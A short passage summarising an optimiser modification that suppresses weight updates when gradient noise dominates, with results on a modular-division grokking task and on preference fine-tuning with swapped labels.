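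The theory also suggests a change to the optimiser. A weight should move only if its squared average gradient over the batch exceeds the variance of the gradient divided by $b-1$, where $b$ is the batch size, since sampling noise alone could produce a smaller average. The justification is exact for small steps on fresh batches but weakens when training reuses examples over many epochs. On a modular division task where networks usually memorise long before they generalise, a practical version of this rule reached 95% test accuracy after 5,950 steps, while the standard optimiser, AdamW, took 29,450. When a small language model was fine-tuned on preference data with 30% of the labels swapped, the rule raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1%. These experiments support the modified optimiser but do not test whether ordinary gradient descent suppresses noise in the same way.
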